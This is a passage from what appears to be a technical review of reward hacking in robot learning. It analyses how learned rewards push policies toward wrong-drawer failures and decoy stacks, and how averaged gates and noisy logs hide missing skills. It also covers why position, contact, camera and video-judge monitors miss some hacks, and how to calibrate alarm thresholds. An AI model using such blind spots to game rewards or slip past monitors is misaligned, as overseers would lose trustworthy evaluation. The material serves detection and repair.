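The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if both policies produce every rollout with the same probability, and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence for rollouts $\tau$ turns the expression into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}\right]$$

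Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of $\pi_0$. A divergence is never negative, so the maximum occurs where the two are equal:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{M},\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The optimised policy therefore produces the same rollouts as the initial one, but in proportions weighted by the exponential of their reward. If an outcome $c$ had probability $p_0(c)$ at the start, its new probability is $p_0(c)\,M_c/M$, where $M_c$ is the average weight of rollouts with that outcome. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, which gives

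$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for the outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all rollouts. An outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the overall average, even if it scores lower than a success.

A rough calculation for the drawer task gives every rollout the average Robometer score for its outcome and sets $\beta$ to 1:

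| Outcome | Average score | Initial share | Share after reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58.4% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of the other failures. Luo and colleagues did the full calculation with the individual scores, choosing $\beta$ to match the increase in reward that training achieved. The calculation predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The second prediction may have been too low because the formula can only redistribute behaviour that the initial policy shows, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

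The explanation also implies that a reward that scores wrong-drawer failures below average should not make them more frequent. Luo and colleagues tested this on the second starting policy with a classifier they had trained on outcome labels from the simulator. The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 over all rollouts. After six training runs with the classifier's scores as the reward, success had risen by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures had not increased.

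Under strong optimisation, an outcome's average score matters less than which outcome gets the highest individual scores. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed sets of starting noise for the diffusion policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts while successes fell from 12 to 4. The drop in successes would have exposed this problem, but in the main experiment the success rate gave no warning.

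### Predicting the effect before training

Because the rule needs only rollouts from the initial policy, developers can apply it before training. They label the outcome of each rollout, score the rollout with the proposed reward and compare the averages. In these experiments that took 120 to 512 rollouts, while one training run took 5,040.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on another task, in which a simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube of nearly the same red stood in a second position. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so whenever it stacked the decoy it gave up a chance to stack the target. The two kinds of stack therefore compete with each other, and the relevant question is which of them scores higher. Robometer's average scores were:

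| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A cube's position affected the score more than whether it was the target or the decoy. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, a decoy stack scored 0.67 and a target stack 0.55, so the rule predicted more decoy stacks. With the cubes swapped, a decoy stack scored 0.52 and a target stack 0.73, so the rule predicted no increase in decoy stacks.

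Both predictions held. In the flagged placement, three runs of Robometer training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of rollouts, while training on the correct outcome eliminated them. In the swapped placement, Robometer training reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero. A third test mixed near-red and blue decoys, with the target in the first position. The rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks again fell to zero.

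Luo and colleagues fixed these predictions before training, which makes them more convincing than explanations made afterwards. But the method depends on choosing the right comparison. If they had compared decoy stacks with all rollouts, as they did in the drawer task, they would have wrongly predicted an increase in the swapped placement, because 0.52 is above the overall average of 0.34. Users therefore need to know which behaviours the policy substitutes for one another.

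Across nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, the method correctly predicted five increases and four cases with no increase. Seven of these predictions came before training. The nine cases share two tasks and a few starting policies, so they are not nine independent confirmations. The method also requires someone to name the unwanted outcome beforehand, and it can't predict a trick that the starting policy never produces.

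### Repairing the reward by re-rendering

A possible repair, based on this rule, is to remove the score a rollout gains by moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, the program restores the simulator state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the picture again. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction did not name that drawer, the new pictures show a cabinet in which nothing has moved.

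Re-rendering lowered the average score of the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the correct outcome did. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, the repair eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

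The repaired policies also opened the wrong drawer less often on the real arm, in 10.8% of 120 trials compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about equally often. Luo and colleagues ran these trials after the others instead of interleaving them, so this comparison is slightly weaker than the earlier one.

Re-rendering the pictures without resetting any objects did not help, which indicates that the reset was responsible for the improvement. A simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever another object moved also failed, because successful rollouts usually nudge the other drawers.

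Training with this repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. The repaired reward also doesn't depend on what happens to any other object. A policy could open both drawers without losing reward, so designers who care about side effects still need to measure them separately.

### A simulated humanoid with a twisted waist

The drawer experiment concerns a learned reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) argues that similar failures can affect any number developers use to steer or judge training, including the tests that decide when a robot moves on to harder exercises. The examples come from a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, that learned to walk and then learned other skills over 13,500 training iterations on a laptop.

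This evidence is much more limited. Bora worked alone, tested one robot in simulation and followed a single line of training from one random seed. The examples show how such failures can arise but give little indication of how common they are.

One version of the reward for walking on rough terrain had no term for the waist, and the robot walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. The problem did not show in the logs, where the policy had a higher average reward than a corrected policy (27.4 compared with 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% compared with 5.3%). The two rewards may not be strictly comparable, because the corrected policy was probably also scored on its waist angle.

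Bora explains that if twisting helps even slightly and nothing in the reward opposes it, only the joint limit will stop it. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and a reward for matching it. A monitor could detect the original behaviour from one joint angle by flagging any rollout in which that joint stays at its limit for several seconds. Whether the behaviour is reward hacking depends on the intended task. If the designers wanted only a robot that walks without falling, the twisted robot did this well.

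The same robot also crept forward when it should have stood still. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was

$$e^{-v^2/0.5^2}$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second. At 0.2 m/s this is still 0.85, so creeping costs little, and even a small advantage in balance can outweigh the loss. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. Measuring how far the robot moves during a command to stand would expose this fault without any reference to the reward.

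### A leg lift that passed every check

Bora also tried to teach the robot to stand on one leg by copying a reference motion. The motion started small, and during training a gate increased its size whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

The gate increased the size seven times, each time about as soon as its minimum waiting period allowed, and never blocked an increase. Yet the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, while the logged average error was only about 4 degrees. Requiring the robot not to fall did not help, because it was unlikely to fall with both feet on the ground.

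Averaging had diluted the error. Suppose one of $n$ joints misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$. The average error $\bar e$ then satisfies

$$\bar e\le\frac{\rho\,e^*}{n}+\epsilon$$

With ten joints, a miss of 59 degrees (1.03 radians) during 30% of the motion adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or 0.031 radians, to the average. A gate with threshold $\tau$ will accept any miss smaller than

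$$\frac{n(\tau-\epsilon)}{\rho}$$

If the other errors are at most 0.04 radians, this is 10 × 0.21 / 0.3, or 7 radians. That is more than a full turn, so the gate could never have rejected the robot for failing to lift its leg. This result follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the number of robots tested.

Bora recommends replacing the average with the largest error among the joints that have to move. The gate should also require the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the motion and to reach a minimum height. These conditions test whether the foot left the ground, which a small average error does not show.

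A robot that copied the reference motion exactly would have toppled, because in the lifted pose its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration failed to produce a leg lift. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees removed most of the offset. When Bora played back the corrected motion without any learned policy, the raised foot stayed clear of the ground throughout. The uninformative gate had therefore hidden a mistake in the task as well as the missing skill.

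### Foot height produced by random noise

During training, the algorithm added random noise to the humanoid's actions so the robot would try new movements. The logged height of the lifted foot was 61% to 69% of the target. When Bora ran the same policy without the noise, the foot did not rise at all.

The noise changed the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass, but the foot was still pressing on the ground with about 360 newtons, slightly more than half the robot's weight. Collecting more rollouts would not have corrected the figure, because the noise would have raised the foot in those rollouts too.

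Bora's two proposed remedies are to measure the policy without the added noise and to count height only while the force on the foot is below 1 newton. The second would exclude a foot carrying 360 newtons. If the gate uses the same condition, an independent check of the leg lift needs another measurement.

### Rewards written by a language model

A student project offers some evidence about rewards that language models write. Stanford's *CS224R Final Projects* lists it among the ordinary custom projects, and it should be weighed as coursework. Two students asked GPT-4o to write rewards for two simulated tasks with a Fetch robot arm: picking up an object and moving it to a target, and sliding an object to a target. They compared GPT-4o's first attempt with a reward it revised after seeing training results, as in Eureka.

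For the sliding task, the first attempt was

$$r=-d-0.01\,\lVert a\rVert$$

where $d$ is the object's distance from the target and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the robot's action. There is no bonus for success, so an object that stops just short of the target earns almost as much as one that reaches it. The students measured how closely each rollout's total reward correlated with success:

| Task | Reward | Success | Correlation |
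|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pick and place | First attempt | 37% | 0.88 |
| Pick and place | Revised | 52% | 0.96 |
| Slide | First attempt | 14% | 0.28 |
| Slide | Revised | 64% | 0.87 |

They concluded that reward hacking was less common than they had expected and that only the first sliding reward was clearly flawed. Even that reward's low correlation does not establish reward hacking, because the policy may have failed to learn the task. A high correlation is not much more informative, since another reward for pick and place, which took the lowest of three generated scores, had a correlation of 0.97 but produced a policy that succeeded in only 4% of rollouts.

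The students also counted large actions and abrupt changes between actions. For pick and place, keeping the policy close to a reference policy raised success from 52% to 93%, but the rate of abrupt changes rose from 24.4% to 57.5%. These figures measure the robot's commands, not the forces on the object. The students do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

For the sliding task, recording where the object stopped before and after training would have been more informative. More near misses after training would suggest that the policy was exploiting the missing bonus, while an object that rarely moved would suggest that the robot had not learned to slide it.

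## What positions, contacts and timing cannot show

The checks described so far reduce a rollout to a *trace*, a record of where things were, what touched what and when. If a hacked rollout and an honest one leave the same trace, a monitor that uses only the trace must give both the same verdict, so it either misses the hack or raises a false alarm. Changing the thresholds or adding conditions does not help, because every condition uses the same trace.

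More often the traces of hacked and honest rollouts overlap without all being identical. Suppose a rule flags every trace in a set $A$. Let $P_h(A)$ be the share of hacked rollouts with traces in that set, which is the rule's recall, and let $P_g(A)$ be the share of honest rollouts with traces in it, which is the false-alarm rate. Then for any rule

$$P_h(A)-P_g(A)\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_x\big|P_h(x)-P_g(x)\big|$$

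where the sum runs over all possible traces $x$. The right-hand side, known as the total variation distance, is 0 if hacked and honest rollouts leave every trace equally often and 1 if they have no trace in common. Suppose half of the hacks leave traces that no honest rollout leaves, and the other half look just like honest rollouts. The distance is then 0.5. A rule can catch half of the hacks without any false alarms, but to catch three quarters of them it must also flag half of the honest rollouts.

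Recording another quantity can raise this limit but cannot lower it, since a rule can ignore the new quantity. Monitor designers therefore need to work out which extra measurement would distinguish the rollouts that now look alike.

### Three ties and how to break them

In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues describe a robot that has to wipe a stain off a table. It sweeps a rag across the surface and stops while the stain is still there. A successful wipe could follow the same path with the same pressure for the same time, and the only difference might be that the rag was damp. Pictures of the table before and after the wipe would distinguish the two cases, as would the amount of dirt left in a simulator that models dirt.

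The same benchmark includes robots that wipe with an empty gripper and robots that press a switch without flipping it. A trace can expose both, because the fingers never touch a rag and the switch's angle never changes. But a monitor can use only what the log records, so it would miss the unflipped switch if the log left out the switch's angle.

A screw with a stripped thread can reach the same angle and depth as a tight one while holding nothing together. A monitor can distinguish them by torque, the twisting force on the screwdriver, which climbs steeply as a good screw tightens but stays low on a stripped one. The monitor should check depth as well, because a screw that has gone in crooked also resists turning, usually before its head reaches the surface. It may be able to calculate torque from a simulator's individual contact forces, but not from a log that keeps only the total force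 between two bodies.

In the third case, the robot makes the correct motion with the wrong object. For example, it may be told to bring the salt when a jar of sugar of the same shape stands beside it. If the log records only that "a jar" moved to the tray, it will be the same whichever jar the robot picks. Simulators avoid this by giving every body a name, although someone still has to know which name the instruction refers to. On a real robot, tracking software can confuse two similar objects when they pass close to each other. A camera that reads the labels, or a printed tag on each jar, would distinguish them.

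An extra measurement can also be the same for different behaviours. A picture of a table that looks clean does not show whether the robot removed a stain or left it under the rag, but the rag's position does.

### What happened and why

A trace shows what a robot did but not why, so an accidental knock that lands a cube on its target can look the same as a learned one. Researchers can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by testing the robot in a situation where they predict different behaviour.

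Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, ran such an experiment on simulated robots that had learned from demonstrations. These robots had no reward to hack, but the ambiguity is the same. In one task, the robot had to pick up a cube and place it on a target between one and five times, as instructed, and then press a button. The policy kept a memory of 32 frames spaced evenly over the rollout, and it succeeded in 47 of 50 rollouts. A policy that counted and one that waited for the usual time would have left much the same traces, because the demonstrations were so steadily paced that elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time.

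Zhang and An then made the robot hold still twice for five seconds. Success fell to 16 of 50, and in all 34 failures the robot pressed the button too early. All 16 successes came from rollouts that required only one repetition. When they kept the paused frames out of the policy's memory, success returned to 45 of 50, so the pause itself had not disturbed the robot. Altering only the time stamps in memory also caused errors. With a clock running 1.5 times too fast, the robot pressed early in 32 rollouts, and with a clock at half speed it made extra repetitions in 23.

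An external monitor could detect these failures by counting how often the cube reached the target before the button press. Without the pauses, it would have found almost nothing wrong. Evaluators could use the same approach on a suspected hack in simulation by restarting the rollout many times from a saved state with the cube moved slightly. A learned shortcut should recur in many of the restarts, while a lucky knock should rarely happen again.

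### Estimating poses and contacts on a real robot

So far the monitor has had exact measurements. On a physical robot, software estimates an object's pose from camera images, and even a small error can make the robot appear to break a rule written in simulation. The brick rule requires the brick's lowest point to stay within 0.5 cm of the table until two fingers grip it. Suppose the height estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A brick resting on the table will appear too high in about 16% of readings. Over 20 readings with independent errors, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is $1-0.84^{20}$, about 97%. Averaging several readings would help, but less so if a shadow or a poor viewing angle shifts them all in the same direction.

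Contact is harder to measure than position. There are three common sources, and each captures something different.

Motor current needs no extra hardware. The current in a joint's motor is roughly proportional to the torque it produces, so software can subtract the torque needed to move the arm and support its weight:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{contact}} = k\,i-\tau_{\text{model}}$$

Here $i$ is the current, $k$ converts it to torque, and $\tau_{\text{model}}$ comes from a model of the arm. Any error in the model, such as a wrong estimate of gear friction, looks like contact. A force of 1 newton half a metre from a joint produces 0.5 newton-metres of torque. If friction is uncertain by 1 newton-metre, contacts weaker than 2 newtons at that distance can go unnoticed, so this method would be too imprecise for the brick rule's limit of 1 newton.

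A force sensor in the wrist is not affected by friction in the arm's joints, but it measures only the net force on the hand. When two fingers squeeze a brick from opposite sides, their forces cancel, and the sensor measures little more than the brick's weight once the brick leaves the table. The sensor can therefore detect a lift more easily than a grip.

Touch sensors on the fingertips directly measure how hard the fingers squeeze, but they cover only part of the hand and do not identify what the fingers are touching.

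Zhang and An compared exact contacts with the kind of signals a real robot has. To keep pauses out of the policy's memory, they wrote a program that removes any stretch of a rollout in which the robot and the scene return to an earlier state, unless a contact began or ended in between. One version took contacts from the simulator's list. The other used *non-privileged* signals, which do not require a simulator's hidden state. It treated the gripper as holding something if the fingers had stopped between fully closed and fully open, and the arm as loaded if the net external force on it exceeded a threshold.

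Success did not differ significantly between the two versions in any of 12 comparisons. But when Zhang and An replayed recorded demonstrations, the non-privileged version detected 80% of contact changes in one task, 51% in another and 29% in a third, with almost no false detections. The missed changes may have done little harm because the program also kept any stretch in which the scene had visibly changed. A monitor that had to confirm each touch could not rely on that. Results would probably be worse on a real robot, since the force signal still came from the simulator and had no sensor noise.

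### False successes in joint readings and in images

*Proprioception* is a robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, which nearly every robot already records. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how well these readings reveal false successes compared with a camera.

In the study, a scripted controller moved a simulated pair of arms through two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. A simple check based on proprioception then marked attempts as successes, and the simulator state showed which of these successes were real. Of the 500 marked successes Bedi kept for each task, 238 were false for the cube transfer and 159 for the peg insertion.

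Bedi then tested how well two detectors found the false successes in 150 held-out rollouts per task. One detector used 39 statistics of the arm joints' velocities. The other used only the position and visible area of the object in the final camera image.

| Task | Detector input | False successes caught | True successes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities | 97% | 3% |
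| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities | 65% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 1% |

Joint velocities were nearly as good as the image for the cube but much worse for the peg. Adding force readings made no measurable difference to the proprioceptive detector.

Bedi warns that even the proprioceptive results are optimistic. Over the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average velocity statistic was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The standardised difference, Cohen's $d$, was nevertheless about 1, because the noiseless simulator produced almost no variation within each group. It is the difference between the averages divided by the spread within the groups:

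$$d=\frac{|\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}|}{\sigma}\approx\frac{0.001}{0.001}$$

If sensor noise added a spread of 0.01 to this statistic, $d$ would fall to about 0.1, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. The signal may be less fragile in the next 100 steps, where the averages were 0.2002 and 0.1929, a difference of about 4% that a good sensor might still detect.

It is also unclear what the detector learned. Bedi attributes the cube result to the load on the arm, which changes when a transfer goes wrong. Load can explain a difference in the first 100 steps only if the arm is already holding the cube by then. The detector may instead have picked up how far Bedi had shifted the object, which helps predict failure. The scripted controller moves towards the object's exact position, so the joint velocities reveal the shift. Bedi acknowledges this problem for the peg, and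 it could affect the cube too. A learned policy's joint velocities might not reveal the shift.

The camera results also come from favourable conditions, because the detector only had to find one object of a known colour in a clean rendered image. The study used two tasks and one random seed. Its results are better evidence that a camera adds information about peg insertion than of how accurate a camera would be in a real workshop.

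### What cameras and video judges add

A camera can record what an object is and what it looks like, which would settle the cases of the stain and the salt. A vision-language model usually turns the images into a verdict. This doesn't require a separate rule for each task, but the model makes many mistakes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the figure Song and colleagues cite. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome often depends on whether two parts have made contact.

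More recent judges do better on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) adapted an open vision-language model using about 52,600 recorded attempts. The table compares the adapted model with the original and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| FailBench, average over sources | Gemini 3 Flash | 77% |
| FailBench, assembly | Gemini 3 Flash | 60% |
| Familiar robot, 268 attempts | RoboJev-27B | 95.2% |
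| Familiar robot, 268 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% |
| Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts | RoboJev-27B | 78.2% |
| Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts | Starting model | 79.4% |

The attempts on the familiar robot come from a collection that FailBench also samples. The best FailBench judge scored 78% on FailBench's sample, so newer models have probably improved, although the two samples differ. Chen inspected the test sets while developing the model, so Chen's test is not fully independent. On unfamiliar labs and robots, the adapted model did no better than the original model.

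The share of failures that a judge accepts matters more than its overall accuracy when the aim is to find false successes. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of automated checks on robots, *RoboTwin*'s results show that its own video judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. The survey also describes a judge that accepted 26.1% of failures when given a generic instruction. Tuning the instruction reduced this to zero on the clips tested, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

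The wording of the instruction can also change a verdict. On a set of real-robot recordings, GPT-5.1 rated the same attempt a success under one paraphrase and a failure under another in 15.3% of cases when the paraphrases changed only the vocabulary, and in 30.0% when they described the action and the goal from a different perspective.

### Why video judges miss physical failures

Navasardyan and colleagues inspected some of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol. The judges mostly detected when a robot had handled the wrong object, but they often missed grippers that had closed on nothing and objects that had slipped. They also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. One judge counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

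In another case, the robot had to put some grapes in a box. From one camera the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other views showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and marked the attempt a success. The jaws had never closed, so the gripper's width would have shown that the robot was not holding the grapes.

A gripper in front of an object overlaps it in the image without touching it, much as the hand that blocked the camera appeared to be grasping. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed the contact test in *RoboProbe* around this ambiguity, though they do not measure how often it misleads a judge. Their program finds the frames where the gripper and the object are closest in the image and gives enlarged crops of them to a vision-language model. It also tracks the object's motion and checks for movement without plausible contact beforehand.

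They tested the program on 130 real demonstrations and 761 videos produced by video generators, in which objects often move without being touched. The program scored a randomly chosen video with a contact fault as more suspicious than one without a fault 88.9% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, given 16 evenly spaced frames, did so 80.0% of the time. But the program also raised more false alarms, flagging 17.7% of the real demonstrations for contact faults, compared with Gemini's 8.5%. These results may not carry over to hacked rollouts, since a real robot cannot move an object without physical contact.

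Identity can cause errors as well. In tests by Liang and colleagues, general-purpose models lowered their progress scores hardly more often after a placement at the wrong destination than at other times. Specialised models did so more often but still missed at least half of these errors. Judging a finished attempt may be easier than keeping a running score, which would fit the informal findings from FailBench. But even a final score can be wrong, as it was with the learned rewards that failed to distinguish two drawers.

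Extra views can help. The five evaluators in the survey that accept several cameras as separate inputs all did better with a partly blocked main view and two other cameras than with a single clear view. The number of moments matters too. On unfamiliar robots, Chen's judge separated successes from failures with a probability of 0.89 when given ten frames and the available final views from other cameras, but only 0.78 with a single final frame.

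A rule on the trace costs almost nothing to run, but the cost of using a model varies widely. Chen's model takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, not counting video preparation. Yang and colleagues paid $0.04 to $0.07 per call to Gemini. At one call per rollout, checking the 5,040 rollouts of a single drawer training run would cost roughly $1 with Chen's model and $200 to $350 with Gemini.

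### Combining the channels

Adding more judges that use the same video helps little. Navasardyan and colleagues scored 0.78 with a majority vote of their three strongest judges, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly. The judges often made different mistakes, but none had a direct measurement of contact. Several FailBench sources include recordings of force or sound, which the judges did not receive.

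Combining different signals can help more. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) paired a vision-language model with a statistical check on the consistency of a policy's successive actions. The check caught erratic movement quickly, while the vision-language model was used to detect consistent behaviour that was not advancing the task. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The consistency check requires access to the policy's actions, so it is not an external monitor, but the same pairing would work with a check on positions and contacts.

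The table lists shortcuts that one channel can expose by itself, assuming that its sensor works and has a clear view.

| Shortcut | Channel that exposes it | Why another channel can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing an object to its target | Position over time | A picture of the final state may look correct |
| Hovering in front of an object | Touch sensors | The hand and the object overlap in the image |
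| Closing the gripper on nothing | Gripper width | The arm can still follow the usual path |
| Turning a screw without tightening it | Torque | The screw's angle and depth can be correct |
| Wiping without cleaning | Camera | The path and pressure can be correct |
| Moving the wrong one of two similar objects | Camera or printed tag | The motion and contacts can be correct |

This suggests checking each condition of a rule with the channel that measures it best, instead of using every channel to judge the whole task. For "put the salt on the tray", the camera would identify the jar, the gripper's width and touch sensors would confirm that the robot held it, and the estimated pose would show where it ended up. The rule would require all three conditions to hold.

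Sometimes no channel shows whether a rollout succeeded. Chen asked one person to label 200 videos that robot users had shared publicly, and for 65 of them the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. A monitor should mark such rollouts as unknown, as it would if the camera were covered, and report how many there are. Counting them as successes would hide any hacks among them, and counting them as failures would penalise the policy for a badly placed camera.

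## False alarms, thresholds and how many trials are needed

In the drawer experiment, the robot's worst failure was opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues therefore kept Robometer's score only if no object that the instruction didn't name had moved more than 1 mm, and otherwise set the reward to zero. But a robot that pulls the middle drawer usually nudges the others. Of the initial policy's 88 successes in 512 rollouts, 85 broke the rule. After training with it, the policy succeeded in only 25. Wrong-drawer failures also fell, from 72 to 29, so counting only those failures would have made the rule look effective.

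A monitor that applied the same rule would have flagged 97% of the initial policy's successes. The rule depends on the assumption that only one drawer moves in a good rollout. Any rule about how a robot does its task depends on a similar assumption, and training can produce acceptable behaviour that violates it. In the eight control runs, which rewarded the correct outcome, the success rate rose by an average of 14.5 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain (3.7 points) came from successes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. If the designers don't mind an open upper drawer, a rule against it would raise more false alarms after training that rewards the correct outcome.

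The usual reply to concerns about false alarms is that a flag should prompt a review, not decide whether a rollout is a hack. A false alarm in the reward lowers the reward for a good rollout and so changes what the policy learns. When an external monitor raises a false alarm, someone spends half a minute watching the recording and can judge whether the rollout is a hack, an acceptable method that the rule's author didn't anticipate, or a case that the instruction leaves open.

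This works only if reviewers have time to check the flags and still take them seriously, which is unlikely if nearly every success triggers one. It also lets a team that wants its policy to pass dismiss flags easily, since the team can call almost any odd rollout a new solution. Reviewers should therefore judge the recordings without knowing which policy produced them.

### Setting limits from trusted rollouts

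A better way to choose a limit is to first measure behaviour in trusted rollouts, which are ones that a person has checked and accepted. With 100 trusted drawer openings, the team could record how far the other drawers moved in each, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and set the limit just above the 95th. Using the maximum instead would let one clumsy rollout set the limit.

The trusted rollouts need to vary. If they all come from one scripted expert, the limit will fit that expert's style and the monitor will flag other styles. A hacked rollout included by mistake will widen the limit, so the monitor will accept that hack as normal.

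Limits can also be impossible to meet. Bora at one point required the humanoid's lifted foot to be in the air for at least 50% of the leg swing. The reference motion the robot was copying achieved about 59% at full size but only about 30% at half size, so a perfect copy of the half-size motion would have failed. Bora recommends playing back the reference motion at each size before training and setting the limit no higher than the result. The same test works for a monitor, which should accept a rollout that everyone agrees is good.

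Even a carefully chosen limit is partly arbitrary, so a result should hold across a range of limits. Luo and colleagues counted wrong-drawer failures again, using limits from 5 to 50 mm instead of the original 20 mm. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Limit | First starting policy: Robometer's increase minus the control's | Second starting policy: Robometer's increase |
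|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 mm | 10.9 (6.9 to 14.9) | 3.9 (0.7 to 7.1) |
| 10 mm | 9.6 (5.8 to 13.6) | 3.7 (0.6 to 6.8) |
| 20 mm | 9.2 (5.4 to 13.0) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.8) |
| 30 mm | 8.8 (5.1 to 12.5) | 4.3 (1.5 to 7.1) |
| 40 mm | 8.2 (4.5 to 11.9) | 3.1 (0.3 to 5.9) |
| 50 mm | 7.9 (4.3 to 11.5) | 2.7 (−0.2 to 5.6) |

The effect holds from 5 to 40 mm. At 50 mm the interval for the second starting policy just includes zero, though the estimate barely changes. The choice of 20 mm therefore did not create the result, but the six rows are not separate confirmations because they all use the same rollouts.

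The sweep is also a weaker test than it looks, because every row counts only rollouts that failed the task. A successful rollout that moves the upper drawer by 6 mm is not counted, even at the 5 mm limit. If the rule flagged movement beyond the limit regardless of outcome, its results would probably depend much more on the limit chosen.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee. As Wan and colleagues describe it, the method runs a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes, records the errors, and uses a quantile of them as the margin for later predictions. Some monitors use it to forecast whether a robot will break a rule written in signal temporal logic. If such a monitor predicts that the robot will clear a limit by 3 cm, and nearly all of the monitor's past errors were below 2 cm, only 1 cm of that clearance is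 reliable.

For recorded rollouts, the same idea can set the alarm limit directly. Each of $n$ trusted rollouts gets one score, such as the furthest that any unnamed drawer moved. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the team sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the limit, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trusted rollouts and a 5% target, $k$ is 95.

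If a new acceptable rollout comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places lie above the limit, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the scores are distributed. A 5% target needs at least 19 rollouts, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$ and no score in the list is high enough to serve as the limit.

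The score has to describe the whole rollout, because a limit that 5% of individual time steps exceed would flag about 92% of 50-step rollouts if the steps were independent.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of trusted rollouts the team might have collected. With any one set of 99 rollouts, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. With 999, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

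The guarantee assumes that new acceptable rollouts resemble the calibration ones. A new gripper or a more slippery table can break this assumption. Ordinary training can also break it, because a policy that has become faster than the demonstrations may exceed a speed limit calibrated on them. Training a policy against the detector breaks it more thoroughly. The team can check by having someone label a fresh sample of the trained policy's rollouts and counting how many of the acceptable ones trigger an alarm.

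Conformal calibration also controls only false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm limit, a monitor that gives each rollout a random score can satisfy the guarantee, but it would catch only about 5% of hacks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When hacks are rare, even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 2% of 10,000 rollouts are hacked, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be expected to flag 180 hacked rollouts and 490 clean ones.

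| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacked | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **670** | **9,330** | **10,000** |

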